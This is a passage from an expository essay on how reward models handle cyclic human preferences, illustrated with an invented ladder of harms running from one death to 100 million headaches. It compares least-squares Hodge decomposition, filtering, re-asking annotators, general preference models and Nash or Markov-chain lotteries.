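A gradient has zero curl everywhere because the scores cancel. On the ladder, the curl is 4.97 for the three sets of harms whose majorities form a cycle, measured in the direction of the cycle, and 1.39 for the other seven sets.

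To find the scores, the method looks for the gradient closest to the data, which means minimising

Σ w(i, j) · (r(j) − r(i) − Y(i, j))²

where w(i, j) is the number of answers for the pair. With n harms and equal numbers of answers, setting the derivative for r(i) to zero gives

Σⱼ (r(j) − r(i)) = Σⱼ Y(i, j)

Adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing, so they can be chosen to sum to zero. The left-hand side then equals −n · r(i), and the solution is

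r(i) = −(1/n) · Σⱼ Y(i, j)

Jiang and colleagues identify this as a form of the Borda count. Here it uses log-odds instead of win rates. The death, for example, has log-odds of −1.39 against each of the three middle harms and +2.20 against the headaches.

| Harm | Sum of its log-odds of being worse | Score |
|---|---|---|
| D (flu) | 2.77 | −0.55 |
| E (headaches) | 1.96 | −0.39 |
| C (broken legs) | 0 | 0 |
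| A (death) | −1.96 | 0.39 |
| B (lost legs) | −2.77 | 0.55 |

This is the same order as the Bradley–Terry fit gives for all ten pairs, so it contradicts the same three majorities.

When the data contain only the five pairs in the cycle, the method divides the cycle sum of 7.74 equally and subtracts 1.55 from each judgement. Each of the four steps had log-odds of 1.39, so all four fall to −0.16 and reverse. The judgement about the death and the headaches falls from 2.20 to 0.65 but keeps its direction. The method therefore ranks the death as the worst harm and the headaches as the least bad.

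### How much of the data is cyclic

Subtracting the gradient from the original log-odds leaves the cyclic part. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares, or energies, add up to the energy of the log-odds. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the cyclic part alongside any ranking, as a "certificate of reliability". For the ladder's ten pairs, the total energy is 22.1 and the scores account for only 4.6, so 79% of the energy is cyclic. A developer who saw this figure would know not to trust the ranking.

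A moderate cyclic share is harder to interpret. Suppose 80% of annotators had called the headaches worse than the death, the same majority as for every other pair. The majorities would then form a perfect ranking, but 20% of the energy would still be cyclic. This is because scores would require much larger majorities between harms at opposite ends of the ladder than between neighbours, and here all the majorities are the same size.

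The share also depends on which questions annotators answer and how often. It is 96% when they answer only the five cycle pairs. It falls to 52% if they answer each step ten times as often as the direct comparison, even though every percentage in the data stays the same.

Jiang and colleagues split the cyclic part into local inconsistency, which occurs within sets of three items, and harmonic inconsistency, which appears only around longer loops. They suggest that when the inconsistency is mostly local, the ranking can be trusted to order very different items but not similar ones. Their example is a panel of gourmets who can't agree on how to rank caviar, truffles and foie gras but all prefer them to hot dogs.

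The ladder is an exception. When annotators compare all ten pairs, every longer loop breaks down into sets of three, so all the inconsistency counts as local, even though it comes from comparing the two harms that differ most in severity. When they compare only the five pairs in the cycle, no set of three is complete, and the same inconsistency counts as entirely harmonic. A developer who relied on the distinction between local and harmonic inconsistency could therefore conclude that the comparison between a death and headaches is the safest one in the data.

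### Uncertainty and lost information

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) splits each log-odds into a score part and a cyclic part, and uses Bayesian inference to estimate how certain the split is. The prior pulls small cyclic effects towards zero but leaves large ones mostly unchanged, so a few accidental votes don't look like a real cycle. The output includes the probability that the items can be ranked at all, and a ranking in blocks that shows how finely the data can order them.

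The model can also attribute part of a cycle to known features of a pair. For harms, one such feature could be whether the two differ greatly in severity. If that explained most of the cyclic part, the developer would have evidence that annotators apply something like limited aggregation rather than making mistakes. So far Okahara and colleagues have applied the model to animals competing for dominance, so its use on moral judgements is untested.

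They also warn that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to pairwise choices doesn't cleanly recover the score part. On the ladder, Bradley–Terry and least squares can produce opposite rankings. With only the five cycle pairs, the Bradley–Terry ranking flips when annotators answer each step a third more often than the direct comparison, while the least-squares ranking flips when they do so about 58% more often. If they answer each step 50% more often, Bradley–Terry ranks the headaches worst and least squares ranks the death worst.

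Neither method can preserve the cyclic part, because no scalar reward can represent it. Xing uses the one-eighth rule to estimate the resulting loss, but the rule is only rough for log-odds as large as the ladder's. It gives 0.22 nats per comparison for all ten pairs, while the true figure is 0.16.

In the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed, 4.2% of the energy was cyclic, compared with about 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The excess became weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. So real preferences between chatbots fit a single scale much more closely than the ladder does, though people may be less consistent about harms.

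### Declaring a tie

A developer who doesn't want to choose between the judgements in a cycle can declare all the harms in it equally bad. On the ladder, this makes all five harms equal, whether annotators compare five pairs or ten. It doesn't reverse any majority judgement, but it replaces every one with a tie.

The tie is also a strong moral claim. If one death is exactly as bad as 100 million headaches, then adding one more headache should make the headaches worse than the death. Handfield's man, who refuses to swap flu for migraine even with a small bonus, thinks the two are incomparable, not equally bad. A scalar reward can't represent incomparability, so merging replaces it with equality.

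Merging gives absurd results when the data include more combinations of severity and number. The invented grading rule compares harms by the product of grade and number unless the grades are four apart, in which case the more severe harm is worse. By that rule, one death is worse than 100 million headaches, which are worse than a million lost legs, which are worse than 10,000 deaths, which are worse than one death. These judgements form a cycle, so merging would make one death exactly as bad as 10,000. Whether a tie is a cautious choice therefore depends on which other harms are in the cycle.

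### Filtering with trained models

Makers of large datasets use trained models to find suspicious labels, which they then discard or reverse, and rarely look for individual cycles. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They applied it to 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million to train a family of scalar reward models.

They trained a "gold" reward model on human-verified labels, and another reward model on labels from language models that were shown similar human-verified examples. The filter kept a comparison if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the other reward model or a panel of language models. They also tried reversing discarded labels and adding them back.

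People who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 86% of those the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. The team takes the higher agreement as a sign that its filter resolves conflicting preferences instead of amplifying cycles.

The agreement figures show that the filter finds bad labels, but not that it removes cycles. On the ladder, the five majority labels agree with 82% of annotators' answers and form a complete cycle. Reversing one step removes the cycle but lowers the agreement to 70%, so the goals of high agreement and no cycles conflict here.

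Filtering removes cycles if the developer keeps only labels that match the gold model. A scalar model ranks all the responses to a prompt, and labels that all follow one ranking cannot form a cycle. But the gold model's ranking then determines which judgements are discarded. If the model learned from the ladder's five cycle pairs in equal numbers, filtering would keep the label comparing the death with the headaches and reject the labels for all four steps. If it had seen the steps ten times as often, filtering would keep the four step labels and reject the other one. In either case, a second reward model would be trained on labels that contain no conflict, and nobody who looked only at those labels could tell that there had been one.

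Moral comparisons may never reach the filter. The Skywork annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they couldn't decide. That is sensible for questions about code or facts, and the curated data produced better reward models on standard benchmarks. But the reward model might then be trained on no direct comparison between a death and 100 million headaches, and extrapolate from easier comparisons instead.

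### Asking people again

A developer can show annotators their own cycle and ask which judgement they want to change, instead of correcting the answers for them. This assumes that annotators have a more considered view that the original questions didn't bring out. Baron and colleagues found some support for this in interviews about health conditions. The average inconsistency of person trade-off answers fell by more than half after people saw the conflict. But the participants were correcting ratios, and all the conditions were serious. It is unclear whether people would as readily give up the view that a death is worse than any number of headaches. Some philosophers have known about that conflict for decades and still accept every judgement in it.

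The pooled data may stay cyclic even if every annotator revises their judgements. Suppose all the annotators start with the ladder's full cycle, and each gives up one of its five judgements. If equal numbers give up each judgement, every judgement keeps 80% support, and the majority judgements still form a cycle even though no annotator holds all five. The majority cycle disappears only if at least half of the annotators give up the same judgement.

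The way the interviewer presents the conflict could influence which judgment people revise. If the interviewer asks, "Your other answers imply that the headaches are worse than the death. Do you accept that?", people may reconsider their direct comparison of the death and the headaches. They may instead look for a threshold if the interviewer asks, "You said the death is worse than the headaches. Which of the steps was wrong?" An experiment could test this by assigning the two versions at random and comparing the revisions.

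Asking people again would not cost much. The Skywork team estimates that each comparison cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At those rates, 300 people could answer the ladder's five questions again for between $150 and $1,050, though a conversation about the conflict would take longer than an ordinary comparison. Asking people to rank all five harms in a single list would be cheaper, but a ranked list cannot contain a cycle, so the format would remove the conflict before people could decide how to resolve it.

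### Fitting a formula

A developer can also assume a formula for how bad a harm is and estimate only its parameters. A natural candidate is

badness = v · N^γ

where v is a weight for the severity, N is the number of people and γ is a positive number. If γ is 1, this is full aggregation. If it is less than 1, each additional victim adds less than the one before.

On the ladder alone, the formula does not constrain the scores unless the severity weights come from another source. Each of the five harms has its own severity, so five free weights can reproduce any five scores. A grid that pairs every severity with several numbers of people would make it possible to estimate v and γ separately. Disability weights from health research could also supply v.

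The simplest way to restrict the weights is to assume that severity falls by the same factor at every step. Badness then changes by a constant factor from one harm to the next, so only two strict rankings are possible, from the headaches down to the death or the reverse. If the developer sets the score to minus the logarithm of badness and fits it to all ten pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, the model ranks the headaches as worst. It gives a 75% probability that they are worse than the death, although only 10% of annotators said so. If the developer fits it to only the five cycle pairs, the model ranks the death as worst.

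Whatever the estimate of γ, the formula implies that enough headaches outweigh a death, because N^γ has no upper limit. If a death is a billion times as bad as an hour's headache and γ is 1, a billion headaches equal one death. If γ is 0.5, it takes a billion billion, far more than the world's population could have at once. But then 100 deaths are only ten times as bad as one, which many people would find worse than letting headaches outweigh a death. A developer who chooses this formula over a curve that levels off rejects, before looking at any data, the view that no number of headaches equals a death.

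### Breaking the cycle or spreading the correction

The automatic methods produce the rankings below from the same answers, with the worst harm listed first. The filter reverses any label that contradicts a Bradley–Terry model trained on those answers.

| Method | Five cycle pairs | Answers that agree | All ten pairs | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest reversals | Four-way tie | 70% | E, D, C, B, A | 73% |
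| Least squares | A, B, C, D, E | 34% | D, E, C, A, B | 61% |
| Merging into ties | All equal | – | All equal | – |
| Filtering | A, B, C, D, E | 34% | D, E, C, A, B | 61% |
| Formula with equal severity steps | A, B, C, D, E | 34% | E, D, C, B, A | 73% |

People who favour a single break point out that it keeps most of the annotators' judgements. If someone accidentally swapped the labels on one comparison, it makes sense to correct only that comparison. Least squares would instead spread the error over sound judgements, and on the five cycle pairs it reverses four clear majorities to keep one.

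The case for spreading the correction across judgements is that there is often no evidence about which one is wrong. When several possible reversals are equally small, choosing between them is arbitrary but can determine the result. Least squares gives a unique set of scores, treats equal majorities equally and takes little computation. In a perfectly symmetrical cycle it gives every option the same score, which seems fair because the data favour none of them.

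The result depends on how the developer measures the size of a correction. Squaring penalises one large correction more than several small ones with the same total. Jiang and colleagues also consider adding up absolute values, which makes the fit less sensitive to outliers. On the five cycle pairs, the corrections have to total 7.74, and the sum of absolute values is the same whether all of that falls on one judgement or is divided among five. Minimising the number of reversed judgements favours putting the whole correction on one. To choose between these measures, a developer needs a view about where the cycle came from, which the percentages alone don't provide.

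A more serious objection is that every automatic repair builds in a position on the spectrum argument without making it explicit. With all ten pairs, the minimal reversals give up the claim that a death is worse than the headaches, as a utilitarian would. With five pairs, they place a moral threshold at random. The power formula assumes aggregation. Merging treats harms as equal when hardly anyone believes they are, and filtering reproduces whatever position the gold model learned. A developer may describe any of these as cleaning the data, and users of the model would have no reason to suspect that it involved a moral choice.

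Changing the moral view behind the cycle can also change the outcome. Suppose annotators follow the two-rung version of limited aggregation. The death is then worse than both the flu and the headaches, and the lost legs are worse than the headaches. Every harm is now worse than exactly two others, so if all ten majorities are the same size, least squares gives all five harms the same score. Five rankings tie for the fewest reversals, at three each, and every harm is the least bad in one of them. Minimizing reversals, which produced the utilitarian ranking when only one pair was out of line, therefore no longer selects a single ranking.

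A developer could decide openly which judgement to give up and relabel the data to match. A utilitarian would reverse the answer about the death and the headaches. Someone who thinks that no amount of flu or headaches can outweigh a broken leg would rank the harms C, B, A, E, D. That ranking keeps the judgement about the death and the headaches, but it reverses five of the other nine judgements and matches only 51% of the answers. A best-fit method could select it through a tie-break if the data included only the five cycle pairs, but not if it included all ten. Yet the ranking is as consistent as the utilitarian one, and many people would find it easier to defend.

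## Models that keep cycles, and how a system then chooses

The usual repairs for cyclic data keep a reward model that gives each response a single number. A developer can instead train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer. On the ladder, people prefer the plan whose harm they judge less bad. Such a model can reproduce all of the majority answers, so the developer doesn't have to overrule any of them. But it is still difficult for the system to pick one of the five plans, because each loses to another.

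### Reading two responses together

PairRM, from 2023, is the simplest example. It joins the prompt and both responses into one text, which a language model processes before a final layer predicts the preference (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*). The prediction doesn't have to be a difference between two scores, so the predictions can form a cycle.

Comparing 64 responses with one another this way takes 2,016 readings, while a scalar model needs 64. The prediction also depends on which response comes first. Developers shuffle the order during training, but Zhang and colleagues report that the output remains highly asymmetric. A tester who found a cycle among the ladder's plans would therefore have to run every pair in both orders to check that the order hadn't caused it.

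### Points on a circle

Zhang and colleagues propose a General Preference Model, or GPM, that avoids both problems. It reads each response once and turns it into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In two dimensions, response i gets the vector (aᵢ, bᵢ), and the log-odds that people prefer i to j are

s(i, j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

Swapping i and j reverses the score's sign without changing its size, a property called skew-symmetry, so the order of presentation can't affect the comparison. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces such scores to a generalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory that allows cyclic preferences.

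The GPM gives every vector a length of 1, so in two dimensions each response is a point on a circle. The score is then the sine of the angle from i anticlockwise to j, and a response is preferred to everything in the half-circle anticlockwise from it. Three of the ladder's plans can sit at equal distances:

| Plan | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A (one death) | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B (100 lost legs) | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
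| E (100 million headaches) | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

For A against B, the score is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, which corresponds to a 70% majority. B against E and E against A also score 0.87, so the three preferences form a cycle. The model can also multiply all the scores by a factor that depends on the prompt, and a factor of 1.6 would raise the 70% to 80%.

The whole ladder also fits on one circle. With the five plans at 0°, 60°, 90°, 120° and 210°, the model's preferences match the majority's on all ten pairs. If the plans are evenly spaced, each plan beats the next two, which is the same pattern as in the two-rung version of limited aggregation.

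The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response has a vector of the form (r, 1). The formula then reduces to rᵢ − rⱼ, and the points lie on a straight line instead of a circle. With more dimensions, the GPM adds the scores from several planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n numbers per response are enough to reproduce any set of log-odds among n responses. The proof covers only the responses in the data, so it doesn't guarantee sensible predictions about new ones.

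### A plan that harms nobody

Suppose the official finds a sixth plan that harms nobody, and every annotator prefers it to the other five. A two-dimensional GPM can't represent this together with the ladder's cycle. The other five points would have to lie in the half-circle anticlockwise from the harmless plan, and points within a half-circle can't form a cycle, because each is preferred to every point further anticlockwise. To keep the cycle, the model would have to treat at least one of the harmful plans as no worse than the harmless one.

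Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call an option dominant if it beats every member of a cycle, and show that a GPM needs at least four dimensions to represent both the cycle and the dominant option. They also claim that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every cycle, but their proof covers only one arrangement. It places the members of a long cycle in the same way in every plane and shows that no dominant option fits, though one might fit a different arrangement. Their four-dimensional example puts the cycle in one plane and uses the other for the dominant option, and it works for a cycle of any length. The claim may still hold for sets of judgements more complicated than a single loop.

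Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, or HRC, adds an ordinary score to the GPM's:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + cyclic part

This resembles the Hodge decomposition, except that the network learns both parts during training. The harmless plan can now score high enough to outweigh anything in the cyclic part, whatever the number of dimensions. But Huang and colleagues limit the range of r to keep training stable, so this works only if the range is wide enough.

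The test of this idea used sets of four responses in which one was best on every quality and the other three formed a cycle. A two-dimensional GPM failed to learn the cycle, as the theorem predicts. The HRC found the best response sooner than a four-dimensional GPM and ended with higher accuracy.

However, the two parts may not be fully separate. The second part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues accept that the "cyclic" part may contain some of the ranking, so a developer couldn't use its size to measure how cyclic people's judgements of harm are.

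### What the benchmark results show

Both models do well on cycles that researchers built by letting a different quality, such as honesty, decide each comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that the GPM predicted 100% of these preferences, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50% and 63%. A ranking can get at most two thirds of a three-way cycle right, so the better Bradley–Terry results are close to that limit, although Zhang and colleagues compare the whole range to random guessing.

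The results on ordinary benchmarks are less clear. RewardBench tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses. The GPM averaged 82.3% and the Bradley–Terry model 74.9% when both were built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it. The gap was only 1.3 points with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. On the safety questions, the Bradley–Terry model did slightly better than every GPM based on Gemma and all but one based on Llama.

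RewardBench 2 is harder because a model usually has to pick one correct response out of four. With Gemma-2B-it, the HRC averaged 57.6%, 1.23 points above the best GPM and 1.7 above the Bradley–Terry model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 70.95%, 0.85 points above the best alternative. Much of these small gains may be due to chance, since removing individual components of the HRC changed its average by amounts ranging from a 1.14-point loss to a 0.58-point gain. Huang and colleagues also emphasize the questions with several equally good answers, where the Llama-based HRC scored 74.51% and the alternatives 73.53%. Those percentages fit a set of 102 questions, which would make the difference one answer.

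Neither benchmark tests comparisons between harms that differ in severity and number, and neither requires a model to represent cycles, since a scalar model could get a perfect score by scoring every good response above the bad ones. The gains must therefore come from something other than representing cycles in the test answers. Perhaps the extra numbers per response make training easier. Better accuracy also doesn't show that a model's cycles match those in human preferences.

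Using the GPM to train a language model also gave mixed results. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, the model trained with the GPM beat GPT-4-turbo in 48% of cases, compared with 44% for the model trained with a Bradley–Terry reward. The GPM-trained model also wrote longer answers, which judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, its win rate was 38%, compared with 42% for the Bradley–Terry model.

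A model that can represent cycles can also predict cycles that people's preferences don't contain. For the ladder's five plans, a scalar model learns only four independent differences, while a model that judges pairs freely learns ten log-odds, each of which noise can affect. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train several preference models on the same data and use disagreement between them as a sign of possible error. On the ladder, a cycle that appeared in only some of the models would therefore be suspect. Even one that appeared in all of them would need checking against people's answers because, as Formenti and colleagues point out, the models may agree on a wrong preference.

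### A policy that no other policy beats

Even an accurate pairwise model doesn't settle which plan to choose. The software could run a knockout, in which the winner of each comparison is compared with the next plan, but the order would determine the result. If the plans enter from A to E, the death (A) beats the next three but loses to the headaches (E), so the headaches win. If they enter from E to A, the death wins.

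Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method that doesn't depend on the order. They look for a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. One policy beats another if people prefer its response more than half the time when each policy draws a response at random. The aim is to find

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

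This is a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. Because the game is symmetric, von Neumann's 1928 theorem guarantees a policy that no rival can beat. If both players use it, neither gains by changing, so it is a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls it a von Neumann winner.

If all ten majorities on the ladder are 80%, including the one that prefers the headaches to the death, the solution picks the death, the lost legs and the headaches with probability one third each. The table shows how often people would prefer each plan to these three, and to the lottery as a whole.

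| Plan | Against A | Against B | Against E | Against the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one death) | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| B (100 lost legs) | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| C (10,000 broken legs) | 20% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| D (1 million cases of flu) | 20% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| E (100 million headaches) | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

No plan gets above 50%, so no mixture of plans can either. An official using this system would choose by lottery among one death, 100 lost legs and 100 million headaches. A longer ladder of harms with the same pattern gives the same kind of lottery, among the two gravest harms and the mildest.

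### The case for drawing lots

The lottery imposes no ranking that people didn't state. It also avoids an arbitrary feature of the Bradley–Terry fit, whose ranking of the death and the headaches depends on how often annotators answer each question. As Munos and colleagues point out, a model that takes both responses as input learns a percentage for each pair that doesn't depend on how often the pair appears in the data. The developer still needs some answers for every pair. If annotators had answered only the five questions in the cycle, the network's other five percentages would be guesses, and the lottery would depend on them.

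Drawing lots may also be a fair way to deal with disagreement. The three consistent annotators each chose a different harm as least bad. The full aggregator chose the death, the believer in limited aggregation chose the headaches, and the one who put avoiding death first chose the lost legs. The lottery gives each of them their preferred outcome a third of the time.

Munos and colleagues give a similar example with three responses and three groups of people of nearly equal size. The standard method always picks one response, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes makes it always pick another. The same change shifts the probabilities in the Nash solution only slightly.

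This fairness has limits. If 40% of annotators are full aggregators and the other two views have 30% each, the lottery gives the death a probability of 40%, the headaches 40% and the lost legs 20%, so two groups of the same size get very different shares. Once full aggregators are a majority, the death becomes certain and the other views have no effect. Raheja and Pochhi describe the same loss of minority preferences when a system maximises a scalar reward without a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

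The argument from fairness also assumes that people disagree. If every annotator holds the same cyclic view, the percentages and the lottery can be the same as when annotators disagree, but there are no competing groups to be fair to.

### The case against

Even when no other lottery beats the chosen one, the outcome it draws can be beaten. Most annotators would prefer the headaches to the death, and the lost legs to the headaches. Handfield objected that cyclic preferences leave a person choosing at random. The Nash solution at least rules out the flu and the broken legs, but it can still select the death. A defender can reply that any choice from a cycle will disappoint a majority, so a fair procedure is the best available. Taurek similarly would have tossed a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five.

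But the annotators never said what they think of lotteries. The method assumes that a policy is better if its results win more comparisons, regardless of how much worse the losing results are. Someone who thinks a death is far worse than any number of headaches may find a one-in-three chance of a death unacceptable, however many comparisons the lottery wins. Munos and colleagues tested their method on text summaries, where picking at random among good candidates does no harm.

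The probabilities can also respond strangely to people's judgements. Suppose that, on the original ladder, 90% of annotators rather than 80% consider the headaches less bad than the death. This should count in favour of the headaches, but their chance of being chosen falls from 33% to 30%. The chance of the death also falls to 30%, and that of the lost legs rises to 40%. This happens because the headaches now beat the death by more, so the lottery must put more weight on the lost legs, which beat the headaches. Many systems are also set to give their most probable answer every time, and such a system would always choose the lost legs.

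The official can still be caught in the money pump if they ask about one change of plan at a time. With only two options, the Nash solution always picks the one the majority prefers, so the official would pay for all five changes and return to the headaches. Drawing once from all the plans and keeping the result avoids this. But an official who dislikes the result can run the system again until it picks the plan they wanted, so a fair draw needs a record that someone else can check.

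The result also depends on which plans are on offer. If the headaches are removed, the lottery's chance of selecting the death rises from a third to certainty, because the death beats each of the other three plans. If the death is removed instead, the lottery is certain to select the lost legs. Someone who shares Voorhoeve's view could accept this, since on that view the alternatives affect which claims are relevant. Removing a plan with no chance of selection, such as the flu, does not change the lottery, which in this respect is more stable than the average win rates behind a Bradley–Terry fit.

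### The Markov chain proposal

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that the Nash solution prepares for the worst possible opponent, which may be too pessimistic a goal for training a language model. Their alternative starts from one response and repeatedly replaces it with another, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one. The probability of moving from x to y is proportional to

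π_ref(y) · exp(U(x, y))

where π_ref is the reference model and U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. This is a Markov chain, because each step depends only on the current response. The system's final probabilities are the shares of time that the chain spends on each response in the long run.

On the ladder, this is like an official who never stops changing plans, usually to one that most people prefer. The table assumes that all majorities are 80%, that U is the log-odds and that the reference model produces each plan equally often. The middle column adds a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the reference model. Munos and colleagues also use such a penalty in practice.

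| Plan | Nash lottery | Nash lottery with penalty | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death | 33% | 34% | 30% |
| 100 lost legs | 33% | 24% | 21% |
| 10,000 broken legs | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| 1 million cases of flu | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| 100 million headaches | 33% | 18% | 24% |

Koriyama and Liang prove that their method and the penalised Nash solution nearly agree when preferences are close to fitting a single score. The ladder's preferences are far from fitting one, but the last two columns are still similar. Most of the difference from the plain lottery therefore comes from the reference model.

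The main objection still applies, because the chain leaves a choice between grave harms to chance. It also gives a quarter of the probability to the broken legs and the flu, although large majorities prefer both the death and the lost legs to either of them. And the chain will rarely pick a plan that the reference model rarely writes, unless people strongly prefer it.

A developer can keep the cycle without using either kind of lottery. Before choosing, the system can check whether one plan beats all the others. On the ladder none does, so the system could show the official the five plans and the percentages and let them decide. This check can't detect a cycle with a scalar reward model, because one plan always has the highest score unless there is a tie.
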